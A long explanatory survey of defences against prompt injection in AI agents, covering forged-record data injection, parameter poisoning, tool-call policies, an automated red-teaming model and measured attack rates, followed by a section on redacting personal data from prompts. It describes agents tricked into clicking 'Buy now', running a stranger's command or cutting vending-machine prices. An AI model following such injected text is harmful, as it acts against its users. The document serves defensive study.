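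In their own tests on AgentDyn, at most 0.3% of attacks succeeded. GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks with the defence, compared with 46.7% without one. Most of the 51 attacks that succeeded across their fixed-attack tests avoided the checked arguments. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, and in 21 it was in the text of a message to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague.

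*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026) uses the structure of tool results instead of asking a model to set rules for each task. An email, for example, has its sender in one field and its body in another. SPILLWAY collects addresses and account numbers from identity fields, such as the sender, and allows a call only if its target is among them or the user named it. It refuses a target that also appears in free text. Separate rules delete text that looks like instructions or claims that a payee's account has changed, and a small model can restore some refused calls. When the task was "pay the bill", that model approved a transfer to the attacker until the researchers barred it from using the deleted text.

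In 2,847 attacks on three small models, agents protected by SPILLWAY sent nothing to an attacker's target. They completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 54.0% undefended. One of the deletion rules targets the test's own attack template, which would normally make the result less convincing, but the check alone also stopped every attack on the one model where Lim and colleagues tested it. They replayed attacks written against other defences and did not search for new ones against their own.

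SPILLWAY also assumes that attackers write only free text, which often isn't true for a business. Anyone who emails a company fills in the sender field. In an attack like PipeLeak, an address the attacker enters in the public form might likewise become an approved destination.

### Attacks that change only the facts

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described *agent data injection*, in which false data passes for trusted data. An email tool usually gives the agent each message as a record with a sender field, which the mail service fills in, and a body, which the sender writes. The attacker includes text in the body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with a sender of the attacker's choice. An ordinary parser would parse this as one email, but a language model may treat it as two, the second apparently sent by a colleague.

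An SQL injection depends on exact punctuation, so a program can block it by escaping those characters. An injection against a language model can work without exact punctuation. GPT-5.2 accepted the false record 41.8% of the time when the tool had escaped the quotation marks, and 38.8% of the time when the attacker had used dollar signs instead.

With a false button in a product review, the attack could make Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser click "Buy now" while they were summarising reviews. It could also make Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI run a stranger's command from a comment that seemed to come from a software project's maintainer. The user had asked for the maintainer's fix, so running the command appeared to be part of the task. The coding agents asked for approval, but they justified the command with their own misreading of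 the comment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

The false payee is an example of *parameter poisoning*, in which outside text changes a recipient, amount or location but leaves the action the same. Wang, Ma and colleagues tested 144 such cases in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (November 2026). Without a defence, the attack succeeded 93.1% of the time on Qwen3.6-27B, a small Alibaba model, and 57.6% of the time on GPT-4o.

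The table shows results for both attacks. The data injection tests used GPT-5.2 and the parameter poisoning tests used Qwen3.6-27B.

| Defence | Data injection: attack success | Data injection: clean utility | Parameter poisoning: attack success | Parameter poisoning: clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Spotlighting | Not tested | Not tested | 69.4% | 92.4% |
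| DRIFT | Not tested | Not tested | 39.6% | 86.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Random labels | 28.7% | 83.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AuthorityFlow | Not tested | Not tested | 9.0% | 82.6% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.0% | 36.5% | 0.7% | 43.8% |

The same undefended GPT-5.2 agent followed only 0.2% of 935 ordinary injected instructions. Training seems to have taught it to ignore instructions from untrusted sources but not to question their factual claims. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifier detected none of the 108 data injections, which contain nothing that looks like an instruction.

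CaMeL's separation of the two models did not stop all data injections. Without policies, 25.0% still succeeded, because the quarantined model extracted the false values and the program used them. The normal policies only reduced this to 23.1%, because of the lost tags. The zero in the table comes from CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as a value that decides which branch runs.

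Choi and colleagues suggest adding a random code that an attacker can't guess to each field name. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser already gave buttons random identifiers and resisted the false button. Random codes protect individual fields, but the attack can still add a false entry to a list that the agent totals. Stripping punctuation from outside text also made the attack succeed less often, but it damaged web addresses and file paths that the agent needed.

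AuthorityFlow, the reply from Wang and colleagues, uses a language model to decide which passages may settle which facts for a given request. A hotel review, for example, may inform a recommendation but may not determine the hotel's address. AuthorityFlow then traces each argument in a tool call to its source passages and blocks the call if those passages lack the required authority. Attack success depended heavily on the verifying model, at 9.0% with Qwen3.6-27B and 24.3% with Llama-3.3-70B. The verifier also reads the attacker's text, and the researchers leave testing its resistance to harder attacks for future work.

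*APEX* (2026) argues that tags on data tend to get lost as models rewrite the data. Its software plants random decoy values in untrusted text where the task doesn't need them. If a decoy appears in a proposed payment, the agent has used information it shouldn't have, and the software stops the call.

### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its policies, and that frequent requests for approval wear people down. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that anything requiring end users to think about security policies makes him deeply nervous.

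A language model can write the rules, but how well this works depends on the model. In ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed default rules for each tool, which the researchers reviewed once. A model can then tighten or loosen those rules for each request. Over 60 tasks, Opus loosened two rules and 0.3% of attacks succeeded, while Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67 and 5.8% succeeded. Forbidding any loosening brought attack success to zero with every model tested. But agents then completed only 15% to 18% of the tasks when cheaper models wrote the rules, compared with 36.7% when Opus was free to loosen them.

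Writing policies may be more manageable if a company starts with the few tools that can move money or send data out. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo's tools with three general policies. Many accounts departments already have a rule for paying bills: pay only approved suppliers, and confirm a new account by phone. But some rules are hard to express in CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that its policies check one step at a time, so they can't naturally require that something eventually happens, such as a confirmation after every booking.

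The results for CaMeL and FIDES come from benchmarks, not commercial deployments. In May 2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL* still described CaMeL as a prototype that would need more work before production. Microsoft has published FIDES's code and a tutorial.

Some products check the source of a single argument. Anthropic's rule on which addresses web_fetch may open works like ROPE's. Paul's maze of links got around it because the rule allowed links that an attacker had chosen. A company that builds its own agent can write a similar check for the payee of a payment without adopting the rest of CaMeL.

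## Training a model to ignore injected instructions

A company that buys a finished assistant usually can't add its own checks on each tool call, so it depends heavily on how the model responds to injected instructions. Developers now train their models to ignore these instructions.

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an early version of this training, which they called the *instruction hierarchy*. They ranked text by its source, with the developer's standing instructions first, then the user's messages, then tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. To teach this, they built training examples with conflicting instructions, in which the correct answer was the reply the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email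 that contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, the model learns to write an ordinary summary.

The ranking helps only if the model correctly identifies the source of each passage, and Ye and colleagues found that models often infer this from style. Training also requires many realistic attacks, because a model trained on only a few tricks may not resist a new one. Developers employ *red-teamers*, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, but OpenAI says they cannot produce enough attacks, or varied enough ones, for training.

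### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced an automated red-teamer, a language model trained to write prompt injections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a reward. The attacker trained against a varied group of defending models, which were learning at the same time.

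Each practice scenario specifies which text GPT-Red controls, such as an email body, a web page banner or a tool's output, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an injection, observes the response and tries again, earning a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they can't do well by refusing to act. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones.

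OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. It had already used weaker versions to help train each production model since GPT-5.3. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders cannot use it.

In one comparison, OpenAI rebuilt a set of indirect injection scenarios from an earlier public competition and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people beat an automated search, but that search used a general-purpose model with no special training in attack.

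GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red first practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls, and then used the attack on the real machine. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

### How much attack success fell

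OpenAI reports several results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it tested most:

- On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier.
- "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.
- GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded in 0.05% of attempts, or one in 2,000.
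- On several tests of indirect injection through developer tools and browsing, it resisted more than 97% of the time.

The second attack's name suggests that it uses text imitating the model's private reasoning, which would fit Ye and colleagues' finding that models accept text in that style as their own. OpenAI also reports no loss in the model's ordinary abilities and says it tested for excessive refusals, but gives no figures for either.

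The 0.05% figure is the most impressive but probably the least useful to a company with an email assistant, because it covers direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. A resistance rate of just over 97% would still let through almost three attacks in 100.

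The 0.05% also comes from a test against GPT-Red, the attacker that helped to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI used scenarios that it had kept out of training, so the model had not memorised them. But GPT-Red may rely mostly on certain techniques, and a model trained against them could do worse against an attacker who uses others.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, who tested whether a larger collection of attacks produces a safer model. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and found 4,282.

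The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies, using 40 tasks where simple attacks had already beaten the original model. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. The eight-task gap could be partly luck, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four versions of the experiment.

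The researchers' explanation is that an attack tool repeats whatever works. Once an attack succeeds by claiming that the user's task is already finished, the tool reuses that claim on task after task in different words. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The model then learned to resist thousands of versions of the same few attacks.

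The PIPETTE system sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for a technique it has not used before. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. An agent that only learns to be suspicious may abandon the user's task whenever a document looks odd.

On AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times succeeded on up to four of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before training, a difference of three tasks. The PromptGuard classifier blocked slightly more under one of the attacks, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

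These models are small. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, trained at a far larger scale against varied defenders, which should make its techniques more varied. OpenAI does not report how many distinct techniques GPT-Red uses, so the public can't tell how far the problem applies to it.

### Injection results in system cards

Laboratories publish a *system card*, a long document of safety tests, with a new model. Anthropic's cards have given unusually detailed prompt injection results. VentureBeat reported those for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and later those for Opus 4.8. The extra safeguards in the table are protections that Anthropic adds around the model.

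| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | On | 2.09% |

The same model could look immune to prompt injection or badly exposed to it, depending on the setting. In the graphical tests, the agent looks at a screen and clicks. The coding result also seems to have worsened between the two versions, but the Opus 4.8 test used an adaptive attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, and the earlier test may have been easier.

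Results for later models are much better. Attackers failed against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in all 129 browser scenarios tested, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a general injection test by Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5, released in September, as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards. According to its *System Card* (2026), the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases, and that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. This matters for attacks such as SearchLeak, where a link places the attacker's text in the user's own message,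 because training a model to rank the user above a web page does not lead it to reject that text.

Companies often choose a cheaper model to sort mail or forms in bulk. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test, mostly in graphical computer use. Most of these tests ran without production safeguards.

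### Why the laboratories' figures can't be ranked

OpenAI's 0.05% attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is an average over single attempts, while Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 counts success within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, Anthropic's figure would mean about 0.13% per attempt, which is less than three times OpenAI's rate rather than 40 times.

The remaining gap still doesn't show which model is safer. OpenAI tested its model with direct injections from its own private attacker, which had also helped to train the model. The attacks on Opus 5 came from Gray Swan, an outside firm. The two tests use different tasks and may define success differently. Making a model state a false price is easier than making it email a file.

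Ranking models would require testing each one against the same attacker, with the same number of attempts, in the same setting. Gray Swan's test of several companies' models comes closer to this. Attack success rates were up to 92% for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. These models are now several versions old.

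### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. The chance reaches 50% after about 0.69/*p* attempts, which is 69 attempts at 1% and about 1,390 at 0.05%. Training that halves the success rate doubles the number of attempts needed. This helps against someone who has to type each message by hand, but a program can send a thousand emails with little effort.

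The Opus 4.5 results show that repeated attempts can be far from independent. The chance of at least one success was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, it would have been 38% with ten and over 99% with 100.

A simple model accounts for the difference. Suppose the attacker can never win in 37% of the scenarios and wins 7.5% of attempts in the other 63%. Its average success rate is then 4.7% (0.63 × 7.5%) for one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, very close to the measured figures. The curve can flatten because the attacker succeeds early in the easy scenarios, and further attempts go into scenarios where its methods don't work. Other mixtures would fit three numbers too, so this doesn't prove that Opus 4.5 was immune in 37% of the scenarios.

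When the chance of success varies between cases but stays fixed within each one, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the risk from repeated attempts. The formula can understate the risk if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. For example, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed template every time but often failed against the longer search by Nasr and colleagues, where the formula with *p* = 0 would have predicted no successes.

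Thousands of companies use the same few models, so an attacker who fails 2,000 times on a rented copy before finding a text that works can send that text to every company with a similar assistant. Each company then receives only one message, but it may be far more likely to work than the average attempt in the laboratory's test.

### What a measured rate can promise

A result of zero successful attacks also has a margin of error. If 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, and attackers failed in all of them, the true share of breakable situations could still be as high as about 2.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Test scenarios are not a random sample of one company's work, so the share there could be higher. In a September 2026 correction to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly says of its alignment tests that an absence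 of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

An attack success rate is most useful for comparing two versions of a model under the same test. A company that sees the rate fall from 5.5% to 2.0% has a good reason to upgrade. It still doesn't know how many attacks will succeed, because that also depends on how many people try and how skilled they are. A low rate for injected commands also doesn't show that a model resists false facts, such as the forged records that GPT-5.2 often treated as true.

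A company can learn more by testing the configuration it will deploy, with its own tools, permissions and typical documents, and allowing the attacker several hundred attempts. Published figures measured with safeguards on may reflect vendor software that customers who call the model directly don't receive.

The tolerable rate of successful attacks depends on what the agent can do. If one attack in 50 makes an assistant write a strange draft that an employee then deletes, the company may reasonably accept that rate. Accepting it would be reckless for an agent that pays invoices without review. CaMeL can guarantee that a call its policies forbid never runs, whereas training only makes the model less likely to attempt it.

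Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan incoming content, checks within the model itself, and fixed rules outside the model that restrict which addresses it can open or send information to. Google says it uses the fixed rules because no detector catches every injection. These rules still apply after an injected instruction has fooled the model.

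## Redacting a prompt before it is sent

A company can reduce the personal data that reaches the provider in ordinary prompts by running a *redactor*, which replaces the data with placeholders before the prompt leaves the company's systems. Injection filters, rules on tool calls and model training instead defend against planted instructions.

Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues at the staffing company ManpowerGroup compared four redactors in *Redacting Personal Data* (November 2026). Their example is a service that sends a résumé to a language model and receives a structured profile of the candidate. The redactor sits between the code that assembles the prompt and the code that calls the model.

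### From résumé to placeholders

The redactor works in four steps:

1. Detectors search the assembled prompt for *spans*, which are stretches of text that look like personal data. Each span has a start, an end and a type, such as phone number.
2. Where spans overlap, a fixed rule determines which ones to keep.
3. The redactor replaces each distinct value with a numbered placeholder, so the first phone number becomes [PHONE_NUMBER_1] and the second [PHONE_NUMBER_2].
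4. The service sends the result to the model. Its logs and debugging records store the same redacted text.

A line with a referee's name, job title and phone number reaches the model as "[PERSON_3], Shift Supervisor - [PHONE_NUMBER_2]". The service can keep a table of the original values and put them back into the model's reply.

Numbered placeholders let the model tell people apart. Many redactors use Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, which by default replaces personal data with only its type, such as `<PHONE_NUMBER>`, according to Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer*. A candidate and a referee would then both become `<PERSON>`, and the model could not tell who supervised whom. Microsoft publishes sample code for numbered placeholders, but warns that it may give wrong results when several requests run at once, as they do on a busy server.

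The overlap rule can also leave text behind. In Microsoft's example, "George Washington Square Park", one detector marks "George Washington" as a person and another marks the park named after him. Presidio replaces both spans, so all the marked text is removed. ManpowerGroup's redactors take spans in order of where they start and skip any that overlap one already taken. Here they would replace "George Washington" and leave "Square Park" in the prompt. That is harmless in this example, but in another prompt the leftover text could be the end of an address.

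### Patterns, checksums and context words

The simplest detector is a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes the format of a piece of text. For a US Social Security number, the pattern is three digits, two digits and four digits joined by hyphens.

A pattern can also require certain text beside the value. ManpowerGroup's pattern for ZIP codes looks for a state abbreviation followed by five digits and replaces only the digits, so the prompt still shows that the candidate lives in Memphis, Tennessee. The pattern for dates of birth replaces a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", which leaves the dates of past jobs alone. It would also miss a date of birth written as "born on 04/17/1991".

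Many patterns also match text that isn't personal data. For example, a nine-digit number could be a driver's licence or an order number. Presidio therefore gives each match a score from 0 to 1, raises the score if it finds supporting evidence, and discards matches below a threshold. The table shows four examples from Microsoft's documentation. Three come from a 2019 log in *The Presidio-analyzer decision process*, and the ZIP code comes from *Leveraging context words*.

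| Value | First score | Evidence | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 0.3 | Valid checksum | 1.0 |
| Phone number | 0.5 | The word "phone" nearby | 0.85 |
| ZIP code | 0.01 | The word "zip" nearby | 0.4 |
| Person's name | 0.85 | None | 0.85 |

A *checksum* is a digit calculated from the other digits to catch typing errors. About one random number in ten passes the checksum test for card numbers, so a number that has the right shape and passes is probably a card number. International bank account numbers (IBANs) and UK health service numbers also have checksums. Presidio relies on patterns and context to detect US Social Security and passport numbers, according to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*.

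A *context word* is a word that suggests what a nearby value is. By default, it adds 0.35 to the score, and Presidio raises the result to 0.4 if it is still lower. The word can also come from outside the text. For example, an application can pass Presidio the name of the database column that holds the value, such as "zip".

The threshold then determines which matches count, and it varies widely between products. Presidio's default is 0, according to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference*, so every match counts, and the ZIP pattern would remove any five-digit order number. NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration* lists a default of 0.2 for the company's guardrails toolkit, and deepset, which makes the Haystack toolkit, uses 0.35. An example configuration in *PII, PHI Masking*, from the documentation of the open-source gateway LiteLLM, uses 0.7. With the scores in the table, a threshold of 0.7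 would miss the ZIP code even beside the word "zip", and a phone number with no helpful word beside it.

Labelling data as the wrong type can also mislead the model. In another of LiteLLM's examples, Presidio labels the number after the words "Zip code" as a US driver's licence. Microsoft suggests raising the threshold or removing detectors for data that the company's texts don't contain.

### Finding names

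Names have no fixed format, and a pattern that matched any two capitalised words would also remove job titles, employers and cities. Redaction tools instead use *named-entity recognition*, in which a statistical model trained on labelled text marks the people, places and organisations in a passage. Because the model uses the surrounding words, it can recognise a name that was not in its training data.

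Presidio normally uses spaCy, an open-source language library, to find names. spaCy's models generally don't output a confidence score for each prediction, as Microsoft's *Configuring the NER model* explains, so Presidio assigns every name the same score, 0.85. A threshold of 0.7 therefore keeps every name spaCy finds, and a threshold of 0.9 discards them all. A company can adjust the threshold to balance missed phone numbers against false alarms, but it can't do this for names.

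In the ManpowerGroup tests, the spaCy recogniser sometimes extended a name across a line break into the address below, so the researchers cut every name at the end of its line. It also mistook section headings and the "jack" in "pallet jack" (a hand-operated lifting truck) for people. Equalify, a university project that scans course materials, turned off name recognition because it often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for personal data. The project's redactor therefore can't find the name of a student mentioned in passing.

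A company often already knows whom a text is about, because the text comes from a particular customer's ticket or employee's file. The ManpowerGroup redactors therefore include a *known-person rule*, which takes the candidate's name from the service's records and searches for the full name and each part of it, ignoring capitalization. Microsoft's *Anonymizing known values* describes the same idea for Presidio, including lists of names that apply to a single request.

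This rule is exact, but it misses nicknames and misspellings. It can also remove ordinary words. For a candidate called Will Page, it would delete "will" and "page" throughout the résumé.

### Four designs compared

All four designs use the known-person rule, the same numbered placeholders and the same patterns for street addresses, ZIP codes and dates of birth. They differ in how they find everything else.

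| Design | Other people's names | Emails, phone numbers and similar | Personal values caught | Median time | Loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | Not searched for | Patterns | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Presidio | spaCy through Presidio | Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms | 5,021 ms |
| Hybrid | spaCy through Presidio | Patterns | 100% | 30.23 ms | 1,417 ms |
| Fast hybrid | spaCy alone | Patterns | 100% | 13.48 ms | 1,699 ms |

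Yashwant and colleagues generated 100 synthetic résumés for warehouse jobs. The résumés contained 900 personal values to remove and 600 business terms to keep, such as employers and skills. All four designs kept all 600 terms. Pattern matching alone caught 800 of the personal values and missed every referee's name.

The researchers compared these times with a median model call of 9,120 ms from a separate workload. Presidio, the slowest design, would add 0.41% to such a call, and the fast hybrid would add 0.15%. Saving 13 ms in a request that takes nine seconds hardly seems to justify leaving out name recognition.

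Loading takes longer, but a server that runs all day loads the model only once. Five seconds would matter for software that restarts for each request. The later designs' measured loading times are also too low, because Presidio ran before them and had already loaded some of the same files.

### What the 100% rests on

The 88.9% figure reflects the résumé template more than the redactor. Each résumé contained nine scored values, and the patterns caught all but the referee's name. With two referees on each résumé, the same software would have caught nine of eleven values, or 82%, and with none it would have caught everything.

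The perfect scores have a similar weakness, because the 100 referees shared only five names, always on the same line of the same layout. If those five were a random sample of the names a company meets, a recogniser that found all of them could still miss up to 45% of names (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). With 100 different names, the limit would have been about 3%.

The researchers used varied names, including Kowalczyk, Haddad, Okafor and Lindqvist, because recognisers often do worse on names that are rare in their training data. But the known-person rule finds the candidate's name in every design, whether or not spaCy recognises it, so only the five referees' names tested name recognition.

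The researchers also tuned the redactors for these résumés. Their *stop-list* prevents the redaction of any supposed name that contains a listed word, so "pallet jack" was left in. Under the same rule, the name of a referee called Jack Turner would go to the provider unredacted, though no such referee appeared in the test. Similarly, the researchers got the perfect score for business terms after they had seen which terms the software got wrong.

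Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that the 100% applies only to this collection of texts and that they expect every design to miss something in messy real documents. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2025), which has used Presidio with language models at companies with strict data-sharing rules, also warns that Presidio may miss or misidentify data. More varied benchmarks give a better idea of how often these errors occur.

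A company can adapt the ManpowerGroup test to its own prompts by labelling a few hundred of them and counting the personal data that redaction misses and the useful words it removes. Microsoft advises testing each new detector on representative data before adding it to Presidio. The test set should include documents in every language the company receives, since LiteLLM, for example, treats text as English by default, and ManpowerGroup's patterns cover only US formats.

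The researchers also recommend falling back to pattern matching if the name recogniser fails to load, because they consider leaking some names better than leaking everything. A hospital might prefer to stop the call to the model instead.

### One candidate, two placeholders

Numbered placeholders are supposed to show the model which mentions refer to the same person, but in the ManpowerGroup paper's own example they obscure this for the candidate, Andre Kowalczyk.

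The redactor gives each distinct value its own number, ignoring capitalization. "ANDRE KOWALCZYK" at the top of the résumé and "Andre Kowalczyk" in the service's line about the candidate both become [PERSON_1]. The summary uses only the first name, which is a different value, so "Andre prefers first shift" becomes "[PERSON_2] prefers first shift". The referee, Greta Fontaine, becomes [PERSON_3].

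The model therefore receives a résumé about [PERSON_1] that appears to mention somebody else's working hours. A capable model may guess that they are the same person, because résumés rarely mention other people's working hours. In a support ticket or a long email thread with several people, it would have less basis for that guess.

The comparison checked only whether personal values were removed and business terms were kept, so it could not detect this error and would score the example as perfect. The researchers leave for future work whether placeholders affect the quality of the model's answers.

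A simple fix for the known person would be to give every match from the known-person rule the same number, since the rule finds "Andre" by matching it to part of the candidate's name. This works less well when a relative appears. If the recogniser misses the first name in "Maria Kowalczyk", the known-person rule still replaces the shared surname, and the model receives "Maria [PERSON_1]".

Other people are harder to identify consistently. If an email mentions Greta Fontaine and later Greta, both names probably refer to the same person, but a thread copied to forty colleagues may include two Gretas. Software that merges the names will sometimes attribute one person's words to another, but keeping them separate will sometimes make one person look like two.

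### Text that bypasses the redactor

ManpowerGroup's service sends one document in one call, so the redactor can check everything the model will receive. An agent gathers text from many places, and a redactor that checks only the user's question would miss most of it. For example, a sales manager may ask about a customer by name, and the agent may then retrieve emails containing addresses, phone numbers and the customer's complaint.

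NVIDIA's toolkit can run Presidio on the user's input, the model's output and the documents retrieved for an answer, but the developer has to turn it on separately for each. If it is on only for the user's input, the retrieved documents go to the model unredacted.

Tool results need their own check too. Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running language models, offers a filter for personal data, but the filter does not examine tool results or the values the model writes into tool calls. If an agent looks up a customer in a database, the filter does not block or mask the address that comes back.

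LiteLLM can check a tool's result before the model sees it, according to LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails*, but tool calls don't inherit the checks a developer chose for the original request, so the developer has to set the check to run by default. If a developer writes a custom check and gives it a mode it doesn't support, LiteLLM logs an error, skips the check and starts anyway. LiteLLM then appears to work while personal data passes through. A company can catch such mistakes by sending an invented customer record along each route and looking at what reaches the model.

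Redactors can also miss personal data in attachments and images. Fiddler's check, which also plugs into LiteLLM, scans text and the arguments of tool calls but not images, headers or metadata. A redactor cannot search the text in a photo of a passport until other software extracts it. If the application redacts the extracted text but also attaches the original file, it still sends the personal data.

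An agent's memory can bring back data saved before the company had a redactor. Paul's attack on Claude took the user's employer and home town from summaries of earlier conversations. If the provider stores such summaries or the conversation itself, later requests may refer to them without including the text, so it doesn't pass through the company's redactor again. The company has to redact the text before the agent saves it.

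A single redactor at the last point before a request leaves the company, such as a gateway, covers all the text in the request, including text from tools that developers add later. But a gateway serves many applications and has no record of whom each request is about, so the application has to pass on the name for the known-person rule. If each source has its own redactor instead, the numbering may restart for each one, and [PERSON_1] in the question and [PERSON_1] in a database result could be different people unless the redactors share one table of values.

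Agents also make redaction slower, because they send their whole context window to the model again at each step. Yashwant and colleagues estimate the fast hybrid's time on longer documents by assuming that it grows in proportion to the length of the text. On that assumption, 100,000 characters would take about 2.6 seconds. The software can avoid redacting the same text again by storing the redacted version.

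The redactor also has to finish before the call begins. LiteLLM can run a check at the same time as the model call to save time, but that check can only block the request, because the prompt has already been sent. Another setting masks personal data only in the company's logs, which hides customers' names from employees who read the logs, but the provider still receives them.

The redactor may create a new copy of the data. Presidio can log how it reached each decision, and the log includes every word of the text it analysed. The log is off by default, and turning it on won't show why Presidio missed a name, because it explains only what Presidio detected.

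## How much personal data a trained detector misses

Yashwant and colleagues' redactors were tuned for résumés built from a single template, and real emails and tickets are much less regular. A detector that has learned from many labelled examples may cope better, because it can judge each word by the text around it. The spaCy recogniser learned to find names this way. In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a detector that does the same for eight kinds of data. It is free to download and runs on a laptop, so a company can redact a prompt before sending it to another company.

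### From single words to whole spans

OpenAI built Privacy Filter from a small language model that predicted the next token. It replaced the part that predicts tokens with one that assigns labels, let the model read the text on both sides of each token, and trained it on labelled public and synthetic text. Privacy Filter labels a whole text in one pass, which is much faster than writing out a redacted copy token by token.

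The eight categories are names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web and IP addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Most cover only data about private people, so the model should leave a minister's name or a company's switchboard number in the text.

Each category has four labels, which mark the beginning, inside and end of a span, or a span of a single token. Eight categories with four labels each, plus one "background" label for everything else, make 33. If each word is one token, the sentence "Greta lives at 12 Mill Road" gets these labels:

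| Word | Label |
|---|---|
| Greta | Name, single |
| lives | Background |
| at | Background |
| 12 | Address, beginning |
| Mill | Address, inside |
| Road | Address, end |

The model gives each word a probability for every label, and the most likely labels aren't always consistent with each other. Suppose that in "12 Mill Road" it gives "12" a 0.9 probability of beginning an address and "Road" a 0.9 probability of ending one, with the other 0.1 on background in both cases. For "Mill", it puts 0.55 on background and 0.45 on the inside of an address. Choosing the most likely label for each word separately would leave "Mill" in the prompt, even though the words on either side are labelled as the beginning and end of an address.

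Privacy Filter instead scores whole sequences of labels and excludes impossible ones, such as a beginning label followed by a background label. Only two sequences remain here. Labeling all three words as one address scores 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.9, or about 0.36, and labeling them all as background scores 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.1, or about 0.006. The software therefore removes the whole address.

Even three words have 33³ = 35,937 possible label sequences, so the software can't try them all on a long email. It uses the *Viterbi algorithm*, which moves through the text and keeps only the best sequence so far ending in each of the 33 labels. It compares at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 extensions at each word.

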